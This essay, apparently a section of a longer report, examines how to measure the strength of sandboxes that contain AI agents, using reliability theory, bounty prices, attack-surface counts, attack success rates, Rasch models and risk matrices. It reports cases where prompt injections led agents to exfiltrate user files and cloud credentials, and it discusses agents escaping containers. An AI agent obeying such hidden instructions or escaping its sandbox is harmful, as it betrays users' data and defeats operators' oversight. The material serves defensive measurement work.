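*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) criticises the Orange Book's ratings for recording the safeguards built into a computer system and not how well it withstands attack. Reliability engineers describe a machine by how long it runs before it fails, and the paper proposes treating a security breach as a kind of failure. It replaces elapsed time with the attacker's effort, because a system that nobody attacks can run forever without a breach. Effort covers working time, money,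 skill and experience, so a bribe counts even though paying it takes no time.

Let E be the effort needed for the next breach. It is a random quantity, because nobody knows in advance what the attacker will try or what will work. The security function

R(e) = P(E > e)

is the probability that the system survives an attack of effort e. The hazard rate h(e) = f(e)/R(e), where f is the probability density of E, describes how likely a breach is with the next bit of effort, given that none has happened so far. In the simplest case the hazard is a constant λ. Then R(e) = exp(−λe), and the average effort to breach is 1/λ. An environment with an average of 100 hours would survive a 50-hour attack with a probability of 61%, and one with an average of 200 hours with a probability of 78%.

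Littlewood and colleagues doubted that the hazard would be constant. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, so the hazard falls as those ideas run out. They also learn from failure, which raises it. For example, someone guessing among 1,000 equally likely passwords has a 1 in 1,000 chance on the first guess, but a 1 in 100 chance on the guess after 900 failures. For some systems, R(e) may never reach zero, so even unlimited effort might not produce a breach.

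The average time to breach can mislead when the hazard rate is not constant. Suppose attackers breach environment A within one hour in 10% of attacks and after 1,000 hours in the rest, while environment B always lasts exactly 100 hours. A's average is about 900 hours, nine times B's, yet an attacker with only 10 hours has a 10% chance of breaching A and cannot breach B. Hours are a good unit, but the comparison still depends on how much effort the operator expects an attacker to make.

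### Students attack a university network

To learn what these curves look like, some of the same researchers let people attack a real system. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes the pilot experiment, to their knowledge the first of its kind. The target was a network of 22 workstations and a file server at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, which other people kept using as normal. The researchers planned for 10 to 15 attackers and recruited final-year computer engineering students with a strong interest in computers. They chose students of similar ability because they didn't know how to convert differences in expertise into effort. The attackers had ordinary user accounts, and the researchers planted no flaws. One researcher monitored the activity, and the attackers reported what they did and why.

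A later experiment with undergraduates gave clearer results. *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1996) suggests that an attack has three phases. In the learning phase, attackers rarely succeed except by luck. In the standard phase, they use established methods and succeed much more often. Once they run out of those methods, they enter an innovative phase, where they have to invent new ones and success becomes rare again. Within the standard phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution, as a constant hazard would produce. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) concludes that traditional methods from reliability engineering could apply.

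This is encouraging because it shows that time to breach can be regular enough to model. But the regularity holds only while attackers are working through existing methods, and the subjects were students on an ordinary university network. A well-maintained microVM should have few flaws left that existing methods can exploit, so the innovative phase matters most for it, and breaches in that phase were too rare to model well. Littlewood and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty and recommended starting with systems of modest security, since only those would have enough breaches to study.

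### Whose effort counts?

Suppose a skilled researcher spends 500 hours finding a flaw in a sandbox and then publishes a program that exploits it. The next attacker needs only five minutes. The sandbox hasn't changed, but the effort needed to breach it has fallen by a factor of 6,000. Counting only the first attacker's work overstates how well the sandbox protects people who will face the published program. An average over all attackers depends mostly on how many of them download it.

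Littlewood and colleagues handle this partly by counting only the first breach that uses a particular vulnerability in their model, since many more may follow with little effort. This simplifies the mathematics, but the later breaches also harm the operator.

They also asked how the efforts of several attackers combine. If attackers work independently and the hazard is constant, the probability that a system survives all of them is

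exp[−λ(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)],

so a thousand attacks of one hour each are as dangerous as one attack of a thousand hours. They thought this too simple. A thousand beginners may all try the same ten things, whereas people who divide the work and share what they learn can cover far more ground than their total hours suggest.

Agents make the problem harder. Copies of one model are likely to have similar ideas, so they resemble the thousand beginners. But if they can write notes that later copies read, they resemble the organised group. The amount of work agents do in an hour also varies, since an operator can run one copy or a thousand, and a new model may do in a minute what the previous one couldn't do at all.

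### Money

A market price combines skill, time and equipment into one figure, so they don't have to be added up separately. In 2002 Stuart Schechter, then a doctoral student at Harvard, argued that a system's strength could be measured by what it would cost to find a new way to break in. The maker can estimate this cost by offering a reward to anyone who reports a working attack. If someone claims it, that person presumably expected the search to cost less than the reward. If a large, well-known reward stays unclaimed for years, finding a flaw probably costs more than the reward, at least for people willing to sell to the maker.

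In 2024 Google offered such rewards for virtual machines that run on KVM, the virtualization system in the Linux kernel. It offered $250,000 for a full escape and $20,000 for an attack that only disrupts the host. Firecracker, the engine inside E2B, uses KVM, so this is some evidence of how strong part of E2B's boundary is. The offer doesn't cover Firecracker's own code, which contained both of Firecracker's published vulnerabilities.

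An offer shows what a buyer will pay, which may be far from what it costs to find an attack. Microsoft has offered up to $250,000 for attacks on Hyper-V, its virtualization system. In 2019 Zerodium, a company that bought attacks to resell them, offered up to $500,000 for an escape from the same product. The twofold difference does not reflect a difference in Hyper-V's strength. The higher offer also makes an unclaimed Microsoft reward weaker evidence of strength, because someone who found an escape might have sold it elsewhere.

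The natural use of a cost to break is to compare it with the value of what the environment protects. If an attack costs $250,000 and the data would sell for $10,000, a thief should lose interest. This reasoning works for a custom-built system, but a thief who breaks a popular sandbox can use the same attack on a thousand customers, at $250 each. The comparison also assumes that the attacker cares about profit. An agent trying to break out of its own environment spends its operator's computing budget and may have no plan to sell anything.

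Prices also go out of date quickly. Most of the cost of finding a flaw has been paying scarce specialists for their time, and AI systems now do a growing part of that work. If labour makes up $90,000 of a $100,000 search and AI cuts it to a tenth, the search costs $19,000, even though the sandbox hasn't changed. A reward that went unclaimed in 2024 is evidence about the people who were looking then. Fixing flaws raises the cost, so an old price isn't even a reliable upper limit. A cost to break therefore needs a date, much as a safe's rating needs to list the tools it assumes.

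### Counting the ways in

Counting interfaces requires neither attackers nor markets. Anyone with access to the system can list the interfaces through which it receives or sends data. The total is a whole number with a true zero, so a system with twenty interfaces has twice as many as a system with ten.

Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing developed the most careful measure of this kind from their formal definition of an attack surface. They don't treat all interfaces alike. They give each method, channel and data item a weight, the ratio of the damage an attacker could do with it to the effort of gaining access to it. A method that runs with an administrator's rights gets a high value for damage, and one open to anonymous users gets a low value for effort. They then add up the weights to get three totals:

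(Σ weights of methods, Σ weights of channels, Σ weights of data items).

Manadhata and Wing chose numbers that match the order of the privilege and access levels, so the totals have the same weakness as other sums of ordinal scores. The three totals can also rank programs differently. When they compared two file-transfer programs, ProFTPD had the smaller total for methods, Wu-FTPD had the smaller total for data, and the two tied on channels.

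Perfect weights wouldn't turn the size of the surface into a measure of strength, because the chance of a breach depends on the flaws behind each interface. If interface i has a probability pᵢ of containing a usable flaw, and the flaws are independent, the probability that at least one interface has one is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If an environment has ten interfaces, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of having a flaw, the chance that at least one is flawed is about 0.1%. An environment with a single interface that has a 1 in 10 chance of a flaw is a hundred times as likely to have one, despite having a tenth as many interfaces. So a count can be on a ratio scale as a count and still rank environments in the wrong order of strength. At least one of the two conflicting counts for the five sandbox products must do this.

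Counting interfaces ranks two environments correctly if every interface is equally likely to be flawed, or if one environment's interfaces are a subset of the other's and nothing else differs. Many useful changes meet neither condition. Adding a credential proxy, for example, raises the count but may well strengthen the environment.

An operator could rank environments properly with the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, but no inventory of interfaces includes them. Someone has to measure them by attacking the interfaces and recording how often the attacks succeed.

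## Can test attempts measure containment strength?

If an agent attacks an environment 200 times and gets through 10 times, its success rate is 5%. That rate depends on the attacker and its budget as well as the environment, so it can change while the environment stays the same. A more capable agent might have got through 80 times, and the same agent might have managed 40 with an extra hour for each attempt. The rate still looks more like a measurement than a rubric score does, because it comes from observed events, has a true zero, and doesn't require anyone to decide how much "kernel-enforced" is worth.

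Most of the published figures used here come from tests of prompt injection and jailbreaks, which attack a model's judgement rather than the limits around it. These figures don't measure containment, but they show what we can learn from repeated attempts, and the same arithmetic applies to tests of an environment.

### What a success rate describes

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) covers when two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared. The paper is about jailbreaks, but its answer applies to most testing by attack. A success rate estimates an underlying probability, which is undefined until the testers specify what counts as success, which goals the attackers pursue, and what resources and information the attackers have. Two rates can be compared if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and both tests estimate them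 accurately.

One of their examples is a study that reported an 89% success rate for a new jailbreak and 31% for an older one. The new method collected 392 responses to each harmful request and kept the most promising, while the older one got a single response. If a request has only a 1% chance of working each time, the chance that at least one of 392 tries works is

1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98.

The gap between 89% and 31% could therefore come largely from the number of tries, and it doesn't show which method is better.

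Measured resistance depends heavily on the attacker's budget. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% when the attacker had the maximum budget. Results also depend on the setting. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. In a graphical interface without extra safeguards, it succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th.

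Similar numbers can also describe different things. On one Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in around 5–6% of cases after 100 attempts. On another, according to the news site The Decoder, they succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 5.5% of cases after 15 attempts. Because the benchmarks and the number of attempts differ, these figures don't show that Opus 4.8 is weaker or that the two are about equal. In a test of its browser defences, Anthropic instead calculated the rate as a share of attack attempts. The rate for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards was 1.4%, and the attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. That could mean one or two successes in every environment, or dozens in one and none in the rest.

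Testers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack on Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that runs code in a virtual machine. Hidden instructions in a file got the agent to upload a user's files to an attacker's account, through an address the product needs in order to work. In Anthropic's words, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." A test that counted only escapes from the virtual machine would have recorded this attack as a failure.

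Once testers have settled the definition, containment tests are easier to score than jailbreak tests. A tester can plant a marked file and check whether it turns up outside, whereas a jailbreak test needs a judge, often another model, to decide whether an answer is harmful. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems are each jailbroken in half of attempts, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured rates are still 60% for one and 46% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

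### When no attempt succeeds

Tests of a strong environment will often record no successes at all. Suppose every attempt has the same probability p of success, and the attempts are independent. The probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper bound at 95% confidence, find the p that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
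- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

After 300 attempts with no successes, the upper bound on the success rate is just under 1% per attempt. If the true rate were any higher, all 300 attempts would fail less than 5% of the time. Concluding that there is a 95% chance the rate is below 1% would also require an assumption about how likely the various rates were before the test.

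The Decoder reports that attackers had no success against Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios with a protective feature called Auto Mode turned on. The same calculation gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the attack success rate, assuming the scenarios are a fair sample of those that attackers might use. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failed attacks in a row.

Even a bound of 1% is less reassuring than it sounds if agents will make many attempts. At a rate of 1%, another 300 attempts would produce at least one success about 95% of the time. A less gloomy calculation starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n failures, the chance that the next m attempts also fail is then

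(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

For n = 300, this gives 91% for the next 30 attempts but only about 50% for the next 300. Someone who knows the record of a well-tested microVM would start with a more optimistic estimate, so their result would depend on that record as well as on the test.

The bound also holds only for the attacker and method in the test. Suppose the 300 attempts were ten ideas, each tried 30 times. A model may respond differently each time it reads the same malicious instruction, but a network filter will usually treat the same request the same way. If each idea either always works or always fails, the test amounts to ten trials, and the bound is 26%.

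The attempts may also miss the weak part. Anthropic's engineers found that the virtualization software and gVisor in their products had been dependable, but a network proxy they had written themselves failed. Thousands of attempts to break the virtualization software or gVisor would not have tested the proxy. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt that asked it to send out cloud credentials. Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 tries. The request came from the user, so the model's defences against instructions hidden in other people's text didn't help.

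### Can anyone observe security?

More attempts bring the bound closer to zero, but never to zero. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, develops a general argument from this kind of asymmetry. A single break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. The asymmetry has different consequences for two claims people might make about a safeguard such as a microVM.

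- "A microVM is sufficient" means that every system with one is secure. One break-in refutes it.
- "A microVM is necessary" means that every system without one is insecure. To refute it, someone would have to produce a secure system without a microVM, and nobody can observe that a system is secure.

Experience can therefore correct people who trust a safeguard too much, but not people who demand one that isn't needed. According to the abstract of *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, people can only "ratchet upward" in response to new information.

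Containment ratings are open to this problem, as is the taxonomy's requirement that compute isolation be rated 4 before an agent runs untrusted code. If a company ran such code in plain containers for ten years without noticing a breach, that wouldn't refute the requirement, because its defenders could say the company had been lucky or had missed a breach.

The argument works if "secure" means that no attack can succeed. In the comments on Schneier on Security's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), a blog post about the paper, one reader objected that security is a spectrum. On this view, we can't call a system secure, but we may be able to say how secure it is relative to another. A test could refute such a comparison, for example that plain containers fail more often than microVMs against a particular agent with a particular budget. A requirement based on that comparison could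 be relaxed if the difference turned out to be small.

Other fields have the same problem. For instance, an earlier document can show that an invention isn't new. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) compares security with science and mathematics, where theories and even theorems improve as people find counterexamples, and suggests that security claims should develop the same way. This describes claims of sufficiency well but helps less with claims of necessity because, as Herley argues, nobody can ever observe a counterexample to them. A mathematical proof can also avoid the problem by covering every possible agent, but only within its assumptions.

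### One attempt or a hundred?

An operator usually wants to know about repeated attempts, and a rate for single attempts can be a poor guide to them. If every attempt against Claude Opus 4.7 independently had the 0.1% chance that Anthropic reports for single attempts, the figure after 100 would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%.

The reported 5–6% is well below that, but rounding could explain the whole gap. A figure of 0.1% could be rounded from anything between 0.05% and 0.15%, which would give between 4.9% and 13.9% after 100 independent attempts. A true rate of 0.051% to 0.062% would produce 5–6%. We therefore can't tell from these two figures whether the attempts were independent.

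Rounding can't explain the results for an older model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for one, ten and 100 attempts, which the table compares with two simple statistical models. In the first, each attempt has a 4.7% chance of success in every case. In the second, each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of cases and no chance in the other 37%.

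| Attempts | Reported success | Every case the same | Two kinds of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The second model fits much better, partly because its two numbers were chosen to match the first and last rows. Other mixtures of easy and hard cases would probably fit about as well, and a hundred attempts can't distinguish a case where attempts never succeed from one where they very rarely do. But the results clearly don't fit a model in which every attempt has the same chance of success in every case.

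If the average chance of success on one attempt stays the same, variation between tasks generally lowers the success rate after many independent attempts. For example, two environments might each be tested on 100 tasks and have a single-attempt success rate of 1%. In the first, the attacker has a 1% chance on every task. In the second, the attacker always succeeds on one task and never on the other 99. After 100 attempts at each task, the attacker would have succeeded on about 63 tasks in the first environment and one in the second. Containment may often resemble the second environment, because a flaw in a filter or an isolation engine is either there or not.

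Chouldechova and colleagues saw a related effect in an experiment that varied a setting that makes a model's answers more random. Over most of the range, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20%, but the chance that at least one of 49 responses succeeded went up. More of the harmful requests had gone from almost no chance of success to a small chance, which adds up over 49 tries.

It is therefore better to publish the whole curve of attack success against the number of attempts. Such a curve estimates the security function that Littlewood and colleagues proposed, with attempts as the unit of effort. On Gray Swan's figures, the probability that an attacker succeeds against Opus 4.5 is 5% with one attempt, 34% with ten and 63% with 100. The measured improvement from one model to another also depends on the number of attempts. If the tests of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 were comparable,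 the attacker's success rate fell by a factor of about 47 for one attempt but only about 11 for 100.

### Separating the agent from the environment

Educational testing has a similar problem, because a pupil's mark depends on both the pupil and the questions. One solution is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, which *Agent psychometrics* (2026) and other recent work apply to AI agents. It gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty b. For containment, the task would be to defeat an environment. If P is the probability that the agent succeeds, the model states that

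ln[P / (1 − P)] = θ − b.

The fraction P / (1 − P) is the odds of success, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the odds are 1 to 1, so the agent succeeds half the time.

Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would change none of the predictions, so the zero point is a convention. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) sets it by making the agents' abilities average zero. Differences in difficulty, however, have a definite meaning, as on an interval scale. One environment can even be called "twice as strong" as another if its difficulty is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69, because every agent's odds of defeating it are then half as large.

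The invented results below fit the model perfectly.

| | Environment C | Environment D | Odds against C ÷ odds against D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 80% (odds 4) | 50% (odds 1) | 4 |
| Agent Q | 50% (odds 1) | 20% (odds ¼) | 4 |
| Agent R | 20% (odds ¼) | 5.9% (odds 1/16) | 4 |

The percentages fall by 30, 30 and 14 points between C and D, but the odds always fall by a factor of 4. If C has a difficulty of 0, D has a difficulty of ln 4, or about 1.39. Testing only the weakest agent would give the same difference in difficulty as testing only the strongest. People who rate containment would like a number like this, which depends on the environment and not on the agent being tested.

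Another advantage of the model is that test results could show it to be wrong. If a new agent defeats C 90% of the time, its odds are 9, so its odds against D should be 2.25, or a success rate of 69%. A success rate of only 20% against D over a few hundred attempts would be strong evidence against the single scale.

Now consider two agents with different skills.

| | Environment A | Environment B |
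|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 60% | 10% |
| Agent Y | 10% | 60% |

X's odds of success are 1.5 against A and 1/9 against B, so B is harder for X by a factor of 13.5. For Y, A is harder by the same factor. In log-odds, the difficulty of B minus the difficulty of A would have to be 2.6 for X and −2.6 for Y, so the environments can't each have a single difficulty that holds for both agents. More attempts would make this contradiction more certain. Because the two agents rank the environments in opposite orders, the table also violates single cancellation, the first condition for additive measurement. Both environments have an average success rate of 35%, so comparing averages would hide the reversal.

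Such a reversal could easily happen, for example if A has a poorly maintained isolation engine and B leaves keys where the agent can read them, while X is good at finding software flaws and Y is good at noticing secrets. A tester could then estimate two difficulties for each environment, one for each kind of attack. The two estimates would describe the results accurately, but A would be stronger against attacks that use exposed secrets and B against attacks that use software flaws, so the environments would again have only a partial order.

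### Models fitted to security tests

Researchers have fitted models of this family to AI security tests, though the main examples concern repairing software rather than defeating an environment. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath et al., 2026) tested 11 agents on 250 pieces of software with deliberately added flaws. Each agent had four attempts to find and fix the flaws in each piece without breaking anything else. A Rasch model fitted to the results predicts that, on a task of median difficulty, the four strongest agents have a 77% chance of success, the next two 61% and the other five 42%. Even the strongest agent's predicted chance is below half on 66 of the tasks.

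The same results show signs of the X and Y problem. The researchers sorted the tasks into ten classes of weakness, and each of the four leading agents came first in at least one class. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved, while GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never solved. Some of this will be chance, because the four leaders' overall success rates are within three percentage points of one another, each class has only 17 to 40 tasks, and four attempts is not many. Even so, a Rasch model produces a list of difficulties whether or not one scale suits the data, so a published list isn't evidence that the scale exists. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues recommend reporting results for each class instead of one number.

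Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SecProbe*, use a more flexible model for their 353 repair tasks. Each task has a difficulty β and also a discrimination α, which describes how sharply success depends on ability:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = α(θ − β).

This usually fits data better, but the tasks may no longer have a single ranking. Suppose two tasks both have a difficulty of 0, with discriminations of 2 and 0.5. An agent with an ability of 1 succeeds on the first 88% of the time and on the second 62% of the time. An agent with an ability of −1 succeeds 12% and 38% of the time, respectively. The first task is therefore easier for the strong agent but harder for the weak one. The difference may be small in practice, since Luo and colleagues also fitted a Rasch model as a check, and the two sets of results had a rank correlation of 0.96.

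Strong environments are harder to place on such a scale than repair tasks. In these models, the information one attempt gives about difficulty is proportional to P(1 − P), which is largest when the agent succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, testers need about 25 times as many attempts for the same precision. Luo and colleagues used this to choose tasks suited to each agent's estimated ability, which reduced the number of tasks needed by up to 29.5%. A tester with one environment to rate would have to vary the agents instead, and might not have one strong enough to succeed often.

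If no attempts succeed, the log-odds of success are minus infinity and the estimated difficulty has no upper limit. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) models the log-odds that one AI model's attack on another succeeds as a linear function of the gap between their capabilities. It treats no successes in N trials as a success rate of 1/(2N). That is reasonable for fitting a trend to many pairs of models, but if it were used to rate a single environment, the rating would rise with the number of failed attempts. No successes in 100 attempts would count as 0.5% and none in 1,000 as 0.05%, so the estimated difficulty would rise by 2.3 on the log-odds scale even though the environment hadn't changed.

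Test results are hard to use when they jump from no successes to all successes. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the institute's simulated network, while the two later models, with their safeguards off, solved it in every completed run. On a Rasch scale, the network's difficulty would lie somewhere between the earlier model's ability and the later models' abilities, but these results alone can't locate it more precisely.

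To get success rates between those extremes, testers can deliberately weaken the environment. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, an AISI benchmark by Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, found that language models could identify and exploit vulnerabilities added to containers. A single scale requires that different agents find the same weaknesses hard, and such tests could show whether they do. However, the tests would measure only the difficulty of the added weaknesses. An operator's own container may have none of these, or may have one that nobody has thought to add.

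## Which risk decisions can a rating support?

An operator has to decide where to run an agent, what to let it do there and how much to spend on protection, usually without good estimates of how often the environment would fail. Some of these decisions only require knowing which environment is stronger, while others depend on how likely a breach is and how much damage it would do.

| Decision | What it requires | Can a 0 to 4 rating provide it? |
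|---|---|---|
| Choose between two equally priced, equally useful environments when one dominates | Order within each layer | Yes, if the order is right |
| Apply a minimum requirement | Order within a layer, and an agreed minimum | Yes, except for the minimum itself |
| Flag the weakest layer | Levels that are comparable across layers | Only roughly |
| Pay for an upgrade | The fall in the chance of a breach, and the loss from one | No |
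| Set an insurance premium | The same, plus how often customers' losses coincide | No |
| Give an agent internet access | The added risk, and what the access is worth | No |

### Rules that need only an order

If nono and Leash cost the same and do the job equally well, an operator can choose nono based on the taxonomy's strength scores alone, because none of nono's scores is lower than Leash's and at least one is higher. If nono costs more or is harder to use, the operator has to decide how much the extra strength is worth, which the scores don't measure.

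Minimum requirements are easy to apply but harder to set. The taxonomy requires a 4 for compute isolation to run untrusted code, and anyone can check whether a product qualifies by looking up that score. But the rule excludes gVisor, which did best at resisting escape in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's comparison. Whoever sets a minimum has to weigh the risk of admitting weak products against the risk of excluding adequate ones.

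IEC 62443, a well-developed series of standards for industrial control systems, sets minimum security levels from 1 to 4, defined by the type of attacker a system should withstand. Each system gets separate levels for seven requirements, such as data confidentiality and restricted data flow (Braband 2016, *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*). The operator can set a target for each requirement and check that the installed system meets it, without adding the levels up. The standards also distinguish the level a product can reach when configured correctly from the level it achieves once installed. The taxonomy's fingerprints don't make this distinction.

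A 2015 draft of one part of IEC 62443 gave a formula for calculating the target from a risk score. Assessors would rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiply the two, divide by 4 and convert the result to a level. Braband objected that multiplication isn't defined for ordinal ratings, that the draft didn't justify 4 as the tolerable risk, and that the formula produced one level where the standards require seven. Braband's alternative is to list specific attack scenarios, raise the requirement that falls short in each, and repeat until every scenario is acceptable. This takes longer, but the operator learns what to fix.

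An operator whose agent handles no secrets can ignore a low score for credentials, so the weakest layer isn't always the first one to fix.

### What is an upgrade worth?

Suppose that raising an environment's compute isolation from level 3 to level 4 costs $20,000 a year, and a breach would cost $2 million. Let p₃ and p₄ be the annual chances of a breach before and after. On average, the upgrade saves

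(p₃ − p₄) × $2,000,000

a year. It pays for itself only if p₃ − p₄ is greater than 0.01, which means that it must cut the annual chance of a breach by more than one percentage point.

| Chance at level 3 | Chance at level 4 | Average saving per year | Worth $20,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | $60,000 | Yes |
| 5% | 4.5% | $10,000 | No |
| 0.8% | 0% | $16,000 | No |

The ratings are the same in every row. At most, the operator can infer from them that the upgrade does not raise the chance of a breach, and even that inference needs evidence. The new product might be a microVM with a poorly maintained engine, or most of the risk might come from readable keys, which the upgrade does not remove.

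The operator doesn't always need both probabilities. If the chance at level 3 is below 1%, as in the last row, even a perfect upgrade costs more than it saves. An upper bound from testing could therefore be enough to reject the upgrade, provided the operator can convert a rate per attempt into a rate per year.

This calculation treats a 1% chance of losing $2 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $20,000. A small company that couldn't survive losing $2 million would reasonably pay more than $20,000 to avoid that risk. The $2 million should also include harm to customers and strangers, which a company may be tempted to leave out.

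The same calculation applies to restrictions that make an agent less useful. If internet access adds $50,000 a year to an agent's value, removing it pays only if doing so cuts the annual chance of the same breach by more than 2.5 percentage points.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations avoid exact figures by using a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood categories on one side and severity categories on the other. Each cell has a colour, typically green for acceptable risks, yellow for intermediate ones and red for unacceptable ones. An operator could build a matrix for agents by treating a low containment score as a high likelihood of breach.

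*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes 24 problems with such matrices. One example uses a US military matrix to compare a fuel leak of one ounce five times an hour with a leak of ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency category, but an ounce counts as negligible, so the matrix rates the first leak Medium and the second High. Yet the first loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

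The example comes from work by the risk analyst Tony Cox, whose 2008 paper asked when a matrix can agree with a calculation of risk as probability times impact. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the three conditions that Cox proposed:

- **Weak consistency.** Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
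- **Betweenness.** A risk whose probability and impact grow gradually can't go from green to red without passing through another colour.
- **Consistent colouring.** Risks of equal size get the same colour. No grid can achieve this fully, so Cox enforces it only for red and green.

These conditions rule out nearly every matrix. If we plot probability against impact, a line through risks of equal size slopes downwards, because a higher impact makes up for a lower probability. The edges of the cells, however, are horizontal or vertical. A red cell therefore can't share an edge with a green one, because a line of equal risk would cross that edge, leaving some of the red cell below the line and some of the green cell above it. A red cell also can't be in the bottom row or the left column, because the cells there include risks with almost no probability or almost no impact.

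A three-by-three grid has 19,683 possible colourings with up to three colours. Only one that uses all three meets Cox's conditions. It has green in the left column and bottom row, red in the top right corner, and yellow in the other three cells. A four-by-four grid also has only one valid three-colour scheme. According to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, most of the papers in a review of oil-industry matrices assigned colours inconsistently.

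Even the valid colouring can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose probability and impact both run from 0 to 1, and the grid divides each into equal thirds. An event that is certain to happen and has an impact of 0.3 is green, with a risk of 0.3. An event with a probability of 0.4 and an impact of 0.4 is yellow, although its risk is only 0.16.

Cox's most worrying case arises when the highest-impact risks are also the least likely. In one version, each risk's probability is 0.75 minus its impact, and a two-by-two matrix divides both scales at 0.5. The matrix rates a risk with a probability of 0.4 and an impact of 0.35 as Low, and its size (probability times impact) is 0.14. It rates a risk with a probability of 0.05 and an impact of 0.7 as Medium, but that risk's size is only 0.035. Every Medium risk in this version is smaller than every Low one, so someone who used the matrix to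 decide which of the two was larger would always be wrong and would do better by tossing a coin.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect this pattern to be common because risk management has made many of the most serious hazards rare. Agents' failures may well follow it too, with files wrongly deleted fairly often and customer databases rarely stolen.

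### What defenders of matrices reply

Vatanpour and her colleagues tested Cox's concern on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation, as in Cox's worst case, but every infection the matrix rated medium risk had a higher calculated risk than every infection it rated low. Calculated risks within the low-risk group differed by a factor of about 1,000. The researchers found reversals only after adding four made-up data points based on the trend in the real ones. They recommend keeping matrices and using them to "inform, but not drive" decisions.

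Other defenders point out that a matrix can help people discuss risks even if it can't calculate them. *The risk matrix approach*, a paper on writing medical guidelines, describes the method as useful for considering probability and impact together, despite its poor resolution. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, note that most of the published criticism concerns matrices with numerical scales, though many organisations use categories on at least one side. In their two online experiments, with 2,699 participants, a matrix wasn't always better than a short text at conveying the same information. People understood a matrix better when its labels grew with the quantities they stood for, as in 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, than when the labels ran from 1 to 5.

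These are fair arguments for using a matrix to start a discussion or to separate extreme risks, but not for using it to divide a security budget.

In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) answer the critics by redesigning the matrix. They work for Australia's weather service, and one of their examples is a warning system for heavy rain in Sydney. The forecaster gives the probabilities that a day's rainfall will exceed 100, 150 and 200 millimetres. Each probability falls into one of four bands, divided at 10%, 40% and 70%, which determines a warning level. The service issues the highest of the three levels.

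The rainfall categories overlap deliberately. If they did not overlap, a forecast of a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain would produce no warning, because each chance is below the 10% threshold. A forecast of an 11% chance of moderate rain alone would produce one, even though the first forecast is worse.

Since every category has a numerical definition, the service can score its forecasters against actual rainfall. An operator could use the same design for breaches costing more than $100,000, $1 million and $10 million. Finding out whether those forecasts were accurate would take much longer, because reports of serious breaches are far less frequent than rain.

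### Levels tied to probabilities

Safety engineers already have an ordinal scale whose levels correspond to probabilities. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the probability range for each level for systems that act only on demand, such as an emergency shut-off.

| Level | Average chance of failing when needed | Factor by which it reduces risk |
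|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

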